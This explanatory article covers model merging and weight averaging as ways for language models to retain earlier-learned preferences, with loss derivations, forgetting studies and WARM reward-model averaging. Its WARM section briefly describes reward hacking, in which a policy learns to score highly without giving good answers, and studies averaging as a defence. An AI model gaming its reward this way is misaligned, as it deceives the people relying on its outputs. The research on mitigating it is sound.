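# Weight averaging and model merging to retain earlier learned preferences

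## What is lost when a model learns new preferences, and what does merging change?

Model merging, or weight averaging, combines several neural networks of the same architecture into one by taking a weighted average of their parameters. Engineers use it, among other things, to let a language model learn something new without losing what earlier training taught it.

Developers train a language model in rounds. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus. Later rounds shape how it answers people, and they continue for as long as the developers collect new judgements about what a good answer is. Every round adjusts the same parameters (the weights), so a round meant to add one behaviour can weaken another. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, although the loss is often partial. Developers can address it by training again on all the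 data, old and new, but merging takes less computation. To merge, they average a saved copy of the old weights with the new ones. Experiments are needed to show how much of the old preferences the merged model keeps, but much of the research on merging measures something else, such as resistance to noisy labels or the recovery of lost skills.

### From preference pairs to a trained model

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one of which a human or AI judge has marked as preferred. Before using any pairs, developers usually carry out supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good example answers. The pairs then serve to train a reward model: a language model with an added output layer that gives an answer y to a prompt x a single score, r(x, y). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the usual training loss from the Bradley-Terry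 model, a formula that turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected))

If the two answers get equal scores, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by two points, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. Both depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score does not change them.

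In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model, called the policy, writes answers and a reward model scores them. Training raises the average score minus a penalty, which is β times the KL divergence. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference policy, normally the model before this stage of training.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that, for the best policy under the RLHF objective, the reward equals β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where π is the policy and π_ref is the reference policy. The prompt-only term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so DPO can use the scaled log-ratio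 as the reward in the Bradley-Terry loss.

### A norm that nobody meant to remove

Suppose dataset A consists of health questions. When a user describes a fever and a stiff neck, the preferred answer gives possible causes, says that it cannot replace an examination, and lists the symptoms that call for a doctor. The rejected answer flatly states a diagnosis. After training on A, the model hedges its medical advice. The developers later decide that its answers are too long, so they collect dataset B, with prompts about recipes, spreadsheets and travel, in which the preferred answer is always the shorter one.

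Training on B can make the hedge less likely even though no pair in B concerns medicine or marks a hedge as bad. The hedge adds length, and training that makes extra sentences less likely in general can make this one less likely too. The loss on B doesn't measure this damage. The penalty for moving away from the reference policy offers some protection, since the reference policy at this stage is the model that hedges, but the penalty applies only to the prompts in B. From here on, we call hedging an earlier norm, meaning a preference taught by an earlier dataset, whether or not later data repeats it. Retention is how far the model still follows that norm, measured on held-out pairs or prompts from A.

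Something similar to this example has happened in public models. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. The share of answers with an explicit medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 to 0.97% for 2025. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the count excludes answers that only suggest seeing a doctor. The researchers could not establish the cause because the companies do not publish how they build these safety features. The disclaimers may have disappeared by accident, or the developers may have removed them on purpose.

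### How much a second round erases

A controlled test needs the same model before and after a second dataset. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, ran that test with DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with about eight billion parameters. They trained it with LoRA, a technique that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, here about 1% of the total. Each run had two stages, and the second started from the result of the first, with that result as its reference policy. The researchers chose four pairs of objectives and trained each pair in both orders:

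- helpfulness and harmlessness from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgements from the AI company Anthropic;
- verbosity and coherence from HelpSteer2, where raters scored each attribute separately;
- helpfulness and harmlessness from PKU-SafeRLHF, whose safety pairs often set a refusal against a plainly unsafe answer;
- instruction-following and honesty from UltraFeedback, two objectives that reward much the same answers.

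They report two measures on held-out pairs, both relative to the original Llama model. The reward margin is how much training widened the gap between the chosen and rejected answers, on average. Relative accuracy is the share of pairs for which the gap widened, so 50% means no change on balance. The table shows results for the objective that the model learned first.

| Dataset | First objective → second | Accuracy on the first, after stage 1 → after stage 2 | Margin on the first, after stage 1 → after stage 2 |
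|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | harmless → helpful | 67.0% → 61.4% | 0.925 → 0.707 |
| HH-RLHF | helpful → harmless | 66.1% → 55.4% | 0.731 → 0.228 |
| HelpSteer2 | verbosity → coherence | 86.1% → 80.1% | 4.048 → 3.776 |
| HelpSteer2 | coherence → verbosity | 66.0% → 57.0% | 0.925 → 0.720 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | harmless → helpful | 95.6% → 95.9% | 14.071 → 16.930 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | helpful → harmless | 67.3% → 57.4% | 0.622 → 1.230 |
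| UltraFeedback | instructions → honesty | 85.1% → 87.8% | 8.195 → 15.114 |
| UltraFeedback | honesty → instructions | 82.4% → 84.1% | 5.331 → 13.114 |

In five of the eight runs, the model lost accuracy on what it had learned first, and in the other three it held steady or improved. The losses are substantial relative to the 50% baseline. Helpfulness in HH-RLHF gained 16.1 points in the first stage but kept only 5.4 of them, a loss of two thirds. The UltraFeedback runs did not show this loss because the second dataset largely repeated what the first had taught. Training on instruction-following alone had already brought honesty to 84.3%.

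HH-RLHF is the setting closest to the hedging example. Its two halves share fewer than 1% of their prompts, and the researchers found no pair that the two halves label in opposite ways, yet the earlier preference still weakened. In HelpSteer2, training on a preference about length erased more than half of the model's earlier gain in coherence.

Averages hide part of the loss. In the PKU-SafeRLHF run that trained on helpfulness first, the mean margin on helpfulness doubled while accuracy fell by almost ten points, which can happen when a few pairs gain a lot and many others decline. Preferences that the model has learned well are also not always retained. Bhandari and colleagues sorted the HH-RLHF helpfulness pairs by how strongly the model favoured the chosen answer after stage one. The quarter with the strongest preference lost the most and the weakest quarter barely changed, whereas in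 UltraFeedback the strongest quarter gained the most.

The cause is still unknown. The gradients of the two losses (the directions in which training moves the weights) were close to perpendicular in all eight runs, with cosines between −0.007 and +0.028. They would point in opposite directions if the second objective pushed directly against the first. The researchers suggest drift, unequal signal strength or lack of exposure to the old data as possible causes. They call the evidence suggestive because it covers only the LoRA weights and one fixed batch of old pairs. The study covers one model with one random seed, and it scores fixed answers rather than ones the model writes. But it measures retention of an earlier norm, which few of the merging experiments do.

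### Five ways to respond

A developer who has trained a model on A and now has B can proceed in several ways, which differ mainly in what the developer must still have stored.

| Response | Stored data | Stored weights | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential training: continue on B only | none from A | the current model | one run on B |
| Replay: mix a sample of A into B | a sample of A | the current model | one slightly longer run |
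| Joint retraining: train again on A and B together | all of A | the model from before A | a full run over everything, again for each new dataset |
| Prediction ensemble: keep the models separate and average their outputs | none for training | every model, permanently | every query passes through every model |
| Merging: average the weights | none for training; some held-out pairs to choose the mix | the earlier model, until the merge | one run on B, then simple arithmetic |

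*LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these methods on a sequence of six preference datasets, using the model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Another language model judged the answers. After the last dataset, sequential training averaged 39.7% across the six tasks and replay averaged 49.1%, while joint training reached 57.0%. With replay, the model's score on a task still fell by an average of 6.7 points between learning that task and the end of the sequence, compared with 9.2 points for sequential training. Each stage included supervised fine-tuning as well as DPO, so these figures combine forgetting of preferences with forgetting of imitated answers.

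Li and colleagues combine replay with an operation on the weights. After each task, their method takes the change that training made to the LoRA weights, discards the weakest components, halves the part that overlaps with changes from earlier tasks, and adds the result to the model. When they applied this step to ordinary DPO with replay, the average performance loss on earlier tasks shrank from 7.0 points to almost zero. The operation is more selective than plain averaging, but the result supports the idea behind merging, that editing the update after training can reduce forgetting.

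Replay is common even in work that does not measure whether a model keeps an earlier norm. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) teaches a model new facts, and half of the training data in its preference stage consists of general preference pairs. Average performance on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning fell by only 0.008 in that stage, but the experiment does not isolate how much replay contributed to this stability. Other methods restrict the training steps themselves. *HPSv3++* (2026) updates a reward model for images with orthogonal gradient descent, which removes from each step the directions that would change earlier predictions.

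A developer who no longer has A, because a licence expired or a privacy rule required deletion, cannot use replay or joint retraining. The developer can still combine the predictions of several models in an ensemble, but as Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) point out in *WARM*, the memory and compute this requires grow in proportion to the number of models. Merging produces a single model of the original size.

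### The merge, and four situations in which people use it

Write θ_old for the weights after A and θ_new for the weights after further training on B. The merged model is

θ_merged = (1 − λ)θ_old + λθ_new

where the merging coefficient λ is the share of the later model: 0 gives back the model that hedges, 1 the model that learned brevity. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced a second way to look at this. They define a task vector as the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before it. With τ_B = θ_new − θ_old, the formula becomes θ_old + λτ_B, which is the old model plus a scaled-down version of what B taught it.

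Task vectors encode behaviour. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model, which cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8% with little change in the model's general ability to predict text. But a single λ shrinks every part of the update by the same factor, including the part that made the answers shorter. Merging helps only if the two behaviours respond to λ at different rates, so that at λ = 0.5, for instance, the model keeps most of its brevity and recovers most of its hedging. Finding such a value requires testing for both behaviours, which takes some held-out examples from A.

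The merged model also has to work well, which depends on linear mode connectivity. This means that models on the straight line between the two sets of weights perform about as well as we would expect from the performance of the two original models. *Rewarded soups* (2023) gives a reason to expect this when the two sets of weights are close together. If we approximate each model's output with a linear expansion around the merged weights, the linear terms cancel in the weighted sum, and the merged model behaves like an ensemble that averages the two models' predictions. The error in each expansion grows with the square of the distance from the merged weights.

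Averaging serves different purposes depending on where the models come from. *WARM* fine-tunes several reward models on one preference dataset, varying the order of the examples and settings such as the learning rate, and averages their weights to get a score that is harder to exploit and less sensitive to wrong labels. This kind of averaging cannot restore a norm that all the models have lost. Ten models trained on B after A may all have lost the hedging, and the average would not include the earlier model, which still had it.

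When two policies are trained in parallel from a common starting point, one on preferences A and the other on preferences B, neither can overwrite what the other learned. *Rewarded soups* interpolates between such policies, but they can still interfere when merged. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, estimated the interference between helpfulness and harmlessness in small GPT-2 models by checking how far the task vector for one objective would shift preferences on the other's pairs. The effect was 11 to 35 times smaller with DPO than with supervised fine-tuning. This is encouraging for merging preference-trained models, but the two objectives were learned side by side, so the result does not measure forgetting over time.

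Merging can also average successive checkpoints saved during a single course of training. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) ran three rounds of DPO on a three-billion-parameter Llama model with 10% of the labels deliberately reversed. Before each new round, they merged the policies trained so far, using learned merging weights, and made the result the next reference policy. The final policy won 68.4% of comparisons against the supervised model when the merge drew on several checkpoints, and 63.0% when the learned weights collapsed onto one. All rounds trained for helpfulness, so the experiment tests resistance to noise and over-optimisation, not whether merging preserves an earlier norm. Checkpoint averaging does not always help. Ramé and colleagues tried it within a single reward-model run and got worse results than from averaging models from separate runs, because the early checkpoints were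 less accurate and the late ones were too similar.

In the hedging example, the model trained on B should be merged with its starting point, the model trained on A. Crisostomi's doctoral thesis, *Model Merging* (2026), describes averaging a fine-tuned model with its base to undo forgetting as common but less systematically studied than other uses of merging. It cites language models that specialised in animal sounds or robotics and regained their ability to follow instructions after such a merge. A preference such as hedging is narrower than a general ability like instruction following, and a model can lose it while its scores on general benchmarks stay the same.

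## Why can two fine-tuned models be averaged at all?

A linear model outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, so averaging the weights of two linear models gives exactly the average of their outputs. Neural networks multiply layers of weights together and apply non-linear functions between them, so this result is not guaranteed, and averaging can fail badly even in a tiny network.

Suppose a network has one input x and two hidden units. Each unit multiplies x by its own weight and applies ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero. The output is the sum of the two units. With the weights 1 and −1, the network computes the absolute value of x. With −1 and 1 it computes the same thing, since only the order of the units has changed. Averaging these two networks gives the weights 0 and 0, so the output is zero for every input.

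Large networks have a huge number of such symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the network's function unchanged. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, found that matching the order of the units is often not enough for Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, because their layers also allow rotations and other transformations. After correcting for these too, they could average separately trained GPT-2 models with little or no rise in loss. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, brought the rise close to zero for language models with 160 million parameters, but a small rise remained for models with billions.

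Models that start from the same checkpoint largely avoid this problem, because their units begin in the same order. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) applied an alignment method to the attention heads of separately fine-tuned language models, and the best match left every neuron in place. Some of those models still did not average well, a failure discussed in a later section.

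### The loss barrier

Researchers measure how well two models average by following the loss along the straight line between them. For a loss L on some dataset, the loss barrier is

B = max over λ from 0 to 1 of { L((1−λ)θ_old + λθ_new) − [(1−λ)L(θ_old) + λL(θ_new)] }

The term in square brackets is the interpolation between the losses of the two endpoints, so B is the largest rise in loss above that interpolation. Theus and colleagues call two models linearly mode connected if B is about zero and the endpoints have similar losses.

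In a study of forgetting, the two models usually have different losses on the old data. Suppose the loss on dataset A is 0.2 for the model that hedges and 0.6 for the model after training on B. If the midpoint has a loss of 0.4, the barrier is zero, but half of the increase in loss remains. A zero barrier on old data therefore rules out a collapse in performance between the two models, but it does not show that the merged model has kept the earlier norm. To show that, the merged model's loss has to be well below the interpolated value, which is 0.4 in this example.

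### What shared training does

The term comes from Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They trained pairs of image classifiers that started with identical weights and saw the same data in different orders. When the two runs separated at the start of training, only the smallest network passed the test. For the others, the error on the line between the finished models rose to the level of random guessing. The researchers then trained one network for a while before copying it. The increase in error fell below two percentage points, their threshold for a stable network, when the copies separated after 3% of training for a small network (ResNet-20) or 20% for a larger one (ResNet-50). Copies that separate later also have less time to drift apart, so the researchers repeated the test on two networks with a full-length run after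 the split, and the results did not change.

Fine-tuned models share much more than the first fifth of their training. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned image models from the same pretrained weights on photographs, drawings and chest X-rays. They found no barrier between two fine-tuned runs on the same task, but clear barriers between runs trained from random weights, even when both runs started from the same random weights. The fine-tuned runs also ended closer together. On clip art, for example, their weights were 178 units apart, compared with 822 for the runs from random weights. The distances differed much less on chest X-rays, at 200 and 255, so distance is probably not the whole explanation.

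In both of these studies, the two models learned the same task. Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning*, studied a situation closer to that of a developer with datasets A and B. They trained small image classifiers on one task, then continued training either on a second task alone or on both tasks together. The loss on the first task stayed low along the straight line from the first model to the jointly trained one, and the loss on the second task stayed low along the line from the second-task model to the jointly trained one. But the loss on the first task rose along the line from the first model to the second-task model.

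A good joint solution exists, and straight low-loss paths connect it to both models, but it does not have to lie on the line between them, and a merge with a single λ can search only that line. Replay can move off the line, and *Rehearsal revealed* (2021) found that models trained with replay end up in the same low-loss region as the model of the first task. Mirzadeh and colleagues also found that the straight low-loss path between the joint solution and the first model disappears if the tasks have no structure in common. Hedging and brevity have a lot of structure in common, since both are properties of fluent answers in the same language, but the experiments cover only images.

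### Close weights behave like an ensemble

*Rewarded soups* justifies averaging close models with a linear expansion, and writing it out shows how large the error is. Let f be any smooth output of the model, such as the score that a reward model gives to an answer, or the logarithm of the probability that a policy assigns to it. With τ for the task vector θ_new − θ_old, the merged model lies a distance of λτ from the old model and (1−λ)τ from the new one, so to first order

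f(θ_old) ≈ f(θ_merged) − λ∇f·τ

f(θ_new) ≈ f(θ_merged) + (1−λ)∇f·τ

Here ∇f is the gradient at the merged weights. If we multiply the first line by (1−λ) and the second by λ and add them, the gradient terms cancel:

(1−λ)f(θ_old) + λf(θ_new) ≈ f(θ_merged)

The left side is the output of a prediction ensemble. The leading error is ½λ(1−λ)τᵀHτ, where H contains the second derivatives of f. Halving the distance between the models cuts this error to a quarter but only halves the difference between their outputs.

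*Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues, 2018) made this argument for checkpoints from a single training run and tested it on an image classifier. The predicted probabilities of successive checkpoints differed by 0.126 on average, while those of the averaged model and the ensemble differed by 0.079. The averaged model and the ensemble gave the same label to 95% of the images, compared with at most 87% for successive checkpoints. The approximation is therefore useful but far from exact. *Model soups* (2022) compared the losses of the two approaches and found one term that always favours the ensemble, but is small when the models are similar or the merged model is confident.

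A merged model that behaves like an ensemble compromises between the old and new preferences on every pair. Suppose that on the fever question the old reward model scores the hedged answer two points above the flat diagnosis, and the new one scores it one point below. The ensemble's margin is 2(1−λ) − λ, or 2 − 3λ, so the merged model should prefer the hedged answer as long as λ is below two thirds. On a pair where the old margin is also 2 but the new one is −3, the ensemble's margin is 2 − 5λ. This is negative at λ = 0.5, so an equal average should reverse the earlier preference.

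### How the two losses change with λ

To see what happens to the losses, assume that each dataset's loss is a round bowl with its lowest point at the model trained on it. The old loss is ½a‖θ−θ_old‖² and the new loss ½b‖θ−θ_new‖², where a and b are the curvatures, or how steeply each bowl rises. At the merged model,

old loss = ½aλ²‖τ‖²

new loss = ½b(1−λ)²‖τ‖²

At the midpoint, each loss is a quarter of its value at the opposite endpoint, so half of the update gives three quarters of the improvement on B and a quarter of the damage to A. This is the best reason to hope that a merged model can keep most of both its brevity and its hedging.

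The best value of λ depends on the curvatures. The table sets the distance to 1, with a = 1 and b = 4, so that moving the weights away from their optimum raises the loss faster on the new data than on the old.

| Model | λ | Old loss | New loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Midpoint | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Joint retraining | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| New model | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

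The midpoint has a higher total loss than the unmerged new model. The best merge, at λ = 0.8, matches joint retraining, but only because the example has one dimension, and the developer still has to find that value of λ.

We can add a second coordinate in which the models are also 1 apart but the curvatures are reversed, at 4 for the old loss and 1 for the new. With the same λ in both coordinates, the old loss is 2.5λ² and the new loss is 2.5(1−λ)². Their total is lowest at the midpoint, where it is 1.25, half of the 2.5 for either original model. With the old model at (0, 0) and the new one at (1, 1), joint retraining can reach (0.8, 0.2), where the total is 0.8. No single λ reaches this point because it lies off the line between the models, as joint solutions can in the experiments of Mirzadeh and colleagues.

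### Weighting by curvature

The remedy is to give each weight its own coefficient. Matena and Raffel (2021), in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*, do this with the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a model's predictions react to a change in each weight. For weight number j, it is the average squared derivative of the log-probability of the model's predictions:

F_j = average of (∂ log p(y|x) / ∂θ_j)²

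Fisher merging sets the share of the new model for that weight to

λ_j = F_new,j / (F_old,j + F_new,j)

Substituting the curvatures from the example for F gives 0.8 and 0.2, the same solution as joint retraining. Plain averaging is the special case in which every weight matters equally to both models.

Matena and Raffel note that a small change δ in the weights produces a KL divergence of about ½δᵀFδ between the model's predictions before and after the change, where F is the Fisher information matrix. A merge with coefficient λ moves the old model's weights by λτ, so the KL divergence on the old prompts grows in proportion to λ² as long as the change stays small.

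The method needs examples from A, but only once. Estimating F from N examples takes about as much compute as training on them, and gives one number per weight. A developer who has to delete A could therefore compute F first and keep it, although it takes as much space as another copy of the model. The full Fisher matrix, which also records how pairs of weights interact, would have about 6 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with eight billion parameters. Matena and Raffel keep only its diagonal, which leaves out those interactions. *Merging by Matching Models in Task Parameter Subspaces* (2023) estimated F from the recorded labels instead of the model's own predictions and found that this worked better for merging.

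Matena and Raffel tested Fisher merging on classifiers. When they merged five BERT language models fine-tuned on the same task, it beat plain averaging on all three tasks and came close to a prediction ensemble. They also merged an image model with versions of it fine-tuned on other kinds of images. At the setting that worked best on the new images, Fisher merging kept about one percentage point more accuracy on the original ones. This experiment measured how well the model kept an old ability, not a preference.

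Fisher merging may suit preference pairs less well. For a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, each pair's contribution to F carries the factor P(1−P), where P is the predicted probability that the chosen answer wins. The factor is 0.25 when the model is undecided, 0.10 when the chosen answer leads by two points and 0.007 when it leads by five. Firmly learned preferences therefore add little to F, which makes sense for small changes because they wouldn't reverse a five-point lead. A large change still could, and Fisher merging would do little to prevent it. This is a concern because Bhandari and colleagues found that the most strongly held quarter of helpfulness preferences in HH-RLHF lost the most.

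A simpler option is to choose one coefficient for each layer. In the example, this works as well as Fisher merging if the two coordinates belong to different layers. Neyshabur and colleagues found that the later layers of image models are more sensitive to weight changes than the early ones, which suggests that a single λ for the whole network is too crude. But setting each additional coefficient requires held-out data, and a developer who has lost A may have very little.

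### Where the bowls stop fitting

Real models break most of the assumptions behind this calculation. It assumes that the old model minimizes the old loss, but the Bradley-Terry loss often has no minimum. The loss keeps falling as the margin between the two answers grows, so a model that already ranks every training pair correctly can always lower it further. Training therefore stops at a point where the gradient is not zero. From there, the old loss can rise in proportion to λ instead of λ², so the increase from a small step towards the new model may no longer be negligible.

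Loss rises faster in some directions than in others, so the distance a model's weights move doesn't reliably predict how much it forgets. In experiments by Mirzadeh and colleagues, a model trained on five tasks in sequence ended up closer to the first-task model than a jointly trained model did, yet it performed worse on the first task. The sequentially trained model had moved in directions of high curvature, while the jointly trained one had moved almost perpendicular to them.

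Curvature can also change along the path from the old model to the new one. When Mirzadeh and colleagues trained for 20 epochs (passes over the data) instead of 5, the sequential model also started in a direction of low curvature but still forgot the first task. A Fisher estimate made at the old model would not have shown this change, because it describes curvature only near that model.

Loss can also change smoothly while the behavior users see changes abruptly. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, added random noise to the weights of models with seven or eight billion parameters. Measures based on probabilities changed smoothly, but the share of correct or safe answers stayed the same up to a certain amount of noise and then collapsed. If merging follows the same pattern, how often a model hedges could stay flat over a range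 of λ and then change abruptly, and tests at λ = 0, 0.5 and 1 could easily miss where the change happens.

### Why fine-tuning tends to stay in one region

The argument depends on the models being close. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) begin to explain when fine-tuning keeps them close. They study training with a penalty of ½μ‖θ−θ_0‖² for moving away from the starting weights θ_0. For a squared loss, they prove that after training time t the model has moved by at most C(1−e^(−μt))/μ, where C depends on the initial error and on how sensitive the outputs are to the weights. This bound never exceeds C/μ. Without the penalty it becomes Ct, which keeps growing as training continues. Within a small enough region the model behaves almost linearly, which is the condition the ensemble argument needs. They stress that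 ordinary fine-tuning does not always meet this condition, and that too strong a penalty can make the model worse at learning the new task.

The KL penalty behind RLHF and DPO covers only the new prompts, so under the Fisher approximation it limits the policy's movement in directions that matter for B, but not in directions that matter only for A.

In Chen and colleagues' account, pretraining creates a broad basin, a region of weights within which the model keeps its basic abilities, and later training creates narrower basins for safety, mathematics and coding inside or near it. They measured the safety of Qwen2.5-7B by its responses to harmful requests, and estimate with 99% confidence that moving the weights in more than 90% of random directions leaves the score unchanged at a noise level of 0.01. This result is more directly relevant to retention than the image experiments, because refusing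 harmful requests is an earlier norm in the sense used here. But fine-tuning does not move the weights in random directions. Along the direction in which training on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, had moved the model, the safe region was narrower and its edge steeper. The safety basin was also much smaller in a Mistral model than in Llama or Qwen.

In small networks, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026), in *Flat oceans*, found large regions of weight space where a network's outputs on a given dataset hardly change. These regions are convex, so the average of any two points in a region also lies in it. If training on B moved a model only within such a region for A, every λ would preserve what the model learned from A. In one of their networks, the median distance a model could move in the directions along such a region was about 300 times that in ordinary directions. However, training on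 B alone does not steer the model towards these directions.

In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) connected separately trained image classifiers by curved paths of low loss and found that the curvature of the loss rises between the endpoints. Training on small random batches makes the weights jitter, which raises the loss more where the curvature is higher. The jitter therefore pushes a model on the path back towards the nearest endpoint, even when the loss there is slightly higher. Smaller batches and higher learning rates strengthened the effect. This helps to explain why a model rarely leaves the region where it started. It also means that two models can be connected by a low-loss path and still be separated by a region of higher curvature. The quadratic calculation assumes round bowls, so it leaves this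 out.

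## What does an averaged reward model keep, and what does it discard?

An averaged reward model keeps what its members learned in common and weakens what only some of them learned. This is useful when the differences come from errors in the data, but it could do harm when only one member still retains an earlier norm. Most of the evidence comes from WARM (weight averaged reward models) and concerns errors in the data.

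Ramé and colleagues designed WARM to reduce reward hacking, in which a policy produces answers that score highly without being good. Reward models are vulnerable to this because the policy starts to produce answers unlike any in the preference data as it trains, and because the labels in that data are inconsistent. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, human labellers agreed on only 72.6% of comparisons.

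### How WARM builds one reward model from several

All the reward models start from one language model that has undergone pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. Each needs a new output layer, or head. If the head started with random weights, the first training steps would distort the network's internal features. Ramé and colleagues therefore use linear probing, which trains the head alone while the rest of the network stays frozen, and then start every model with that head. This keeps the models closer to their starting point, which makes linear mode connectivity more likely.

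Next, they fine-tune the models separately on the same preference pairs, varying the order of the pairs, the learning rate and the dropout rate (the share of units switched off at random during training). Some runs also start from different checkpoints, saved after 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning. They call this variant Baklava, after the diamond-shaped pastry, because the training paths spread out from one line and meet again in the average. This makes the models more varied without extra compute, but a checkpoint from too early in the run would make the reward model much less accurate.

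The last step is a uniform average of the M sets of weights:

φ_WARM = (φ_1 + φ_2 + … + φ_M) / M

In the main experiments, the researchers trained ten reward models, ranked them by accuracy on a test set and averaged the best two, the best six or all ten. They report the averaged models' accuracy on the same test set, so those figures are slightly inflated.

All the reward models that WARM averages were trained on the same dataset, so there is no earlier training stage to forget. The experiments measure robustness to wrong labels and unfamiliar answers, not retention. Ramé and colleagues suggest that WARM could support preferences that change over time, because weight averaging has reduced forgetting in other fields, but they do not test this.

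### What the summarisation experiments found

The task was to summarise Reddit posts. A large PaLM language model from Google supplied the preference labels for pairs of summaries, and much smaller PaLM models served as reward models. The test set contained 92,000 pairs of summaries by models that had not written any of the training summaries.

Ramé and colleagues first measured accuracy while linearly interpolating between the weights of two reward models. At every point, accuracy was at least as high as the linear interpolation of the two models' own accuracies. The gains were small, since all the accuracies lay between about 75.8% and 76.5%. Ensembling the two models' predictions gave almost the same curve, as expected from the linear expansion in the previous section.

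When the researchers reversed 25% of the training labels, the weight average agreed with the reversed labels less often than the ensemble did, which means it had memorised fewer errors. It was also slightly less accurate on the correctly labelled training pairs. It did as well as or better than the ensemble on held-out pairs from the same source, and better on summaries by other models. Averaging therefore removed some of what the models had memorised about individual pairs, whether the labels were right or wrong.

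The researchers then used the reward models for best-of-N selection, in which a policy writes N summaries of a post and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. With N as high as 1,000, the summaries picked by a six-model average beat randomly chosen ones in up to 92.5% of comparisons. No other reward model's picks won more than half of their comparisons against the average's picks.

The best-known result comes from reinforcement learning. A larger reward model not used in training scored the policy's summaries higher at first and then much lower as training continued, a sign of reward hacking. Averaging more reward models delayed this decline. A policy trained on the six-model average for 3,500 steps won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained on the best single reward model for 3,000 steps. The judge was the same large PaLM model that had labelled the training data, and no people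 rated the summaries, so the win rate reflects only that model's preferences. Averaging ten models delayed the decline further but did not improve the best policy, perhaps because the four extra models were less accurate.

### Why averaging weights is harsher than averaging scores

Ramé and colleagues analyse a simplified two-layer model to explain the result with reversed labels. The first layer detects features of an answer and the second gives each feature a value. The features are independent, and each training run either learns a feature completely or misses it.

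For a given feature, let f_i be 1 if model i learned it and 0 if it did not. The feature has to pass through both layers to affect the score, so model i gives it a weight of f_i × f_i. This equals f_i, because f_i is either 0 or 1. If a share p of the models learned the feature, then

prediction ensemble: average of (f_i × f_i) = p

weight average: (average of f_i) × (average of f_i) = p × p = p²

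The ensemble multiplies the layers within each model and then averages the results, while the weight average averages each layer across models and then multiplies. With two layers, a feature learned by a fraction p of the models therefore keeps p of its weight in the ensemble but p² in the weight average. A feature that every model learned keeps its full weight either way, while one learned by a tenth of the models keeps a tenth of its weight in the ensemble and a hundredth in the weight average. With L layers, the weight average keeps p^L. Ramé and colleagues derive this result for a very large number of models, where p is the probability that a run learns the feature, but the same algebra holds for a small number if p is the actual fraction that learned it.

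Each run memorises different errors, so p is low for them. Features that help to judge summaries in general turn up in most runs.

### What this implies for a norm taught only once

Weight averaging can suppress a norm that only one dataset taught, just as it suppresses noise. This is an inference, because the derivation assumes that all the models were trained on the same data, but the algebra does not depend on why a model lacks a feature. If one of two reward models learned to prefer hedged medical advice, the preference keeps 1/2 of its weight in an ensemble and 1/4 in a weight average. If one of five learned it, the preference keeps 1/5 and 1/25.

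This can change which answer wins. Suppose the old reward model gives the hedged answer to the fever question 2 extra points for its hedge, the new one gives it none, and both give the flat diagnosis 0.6 extra points for being direct. The ensemble gives the hedge 1 point, the average of 2 and 0, so the hedged answer wins by 0.4 points. The weight-averaged model gives the hedge only 0.5 points, so the flat diagnosis wins by 0.1 points.

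An unequal merge can protect the old norm, but it weakens the new one severely. With a merging coefficient λ, a norm that only the old model learned keeps (1−λ)² of its weight, and one that only the new model learned keeps λ². Keeping half of the old norm's weight requires a λ of about 0.29, which leaves less than 9% of the new norm's weight.

These figures are probably too pessimistic for a model merged with its own predecessor. Training on B starts from a model that hedges and may weaken the preference without removing it. Suppose the feature's strength in each layer falls from 1 to s. The table shows the feature's weight in the later model and after an equal merge with the earlier one.

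| Strength left in each layer (s) | Later model | Prediction ensemble | Weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

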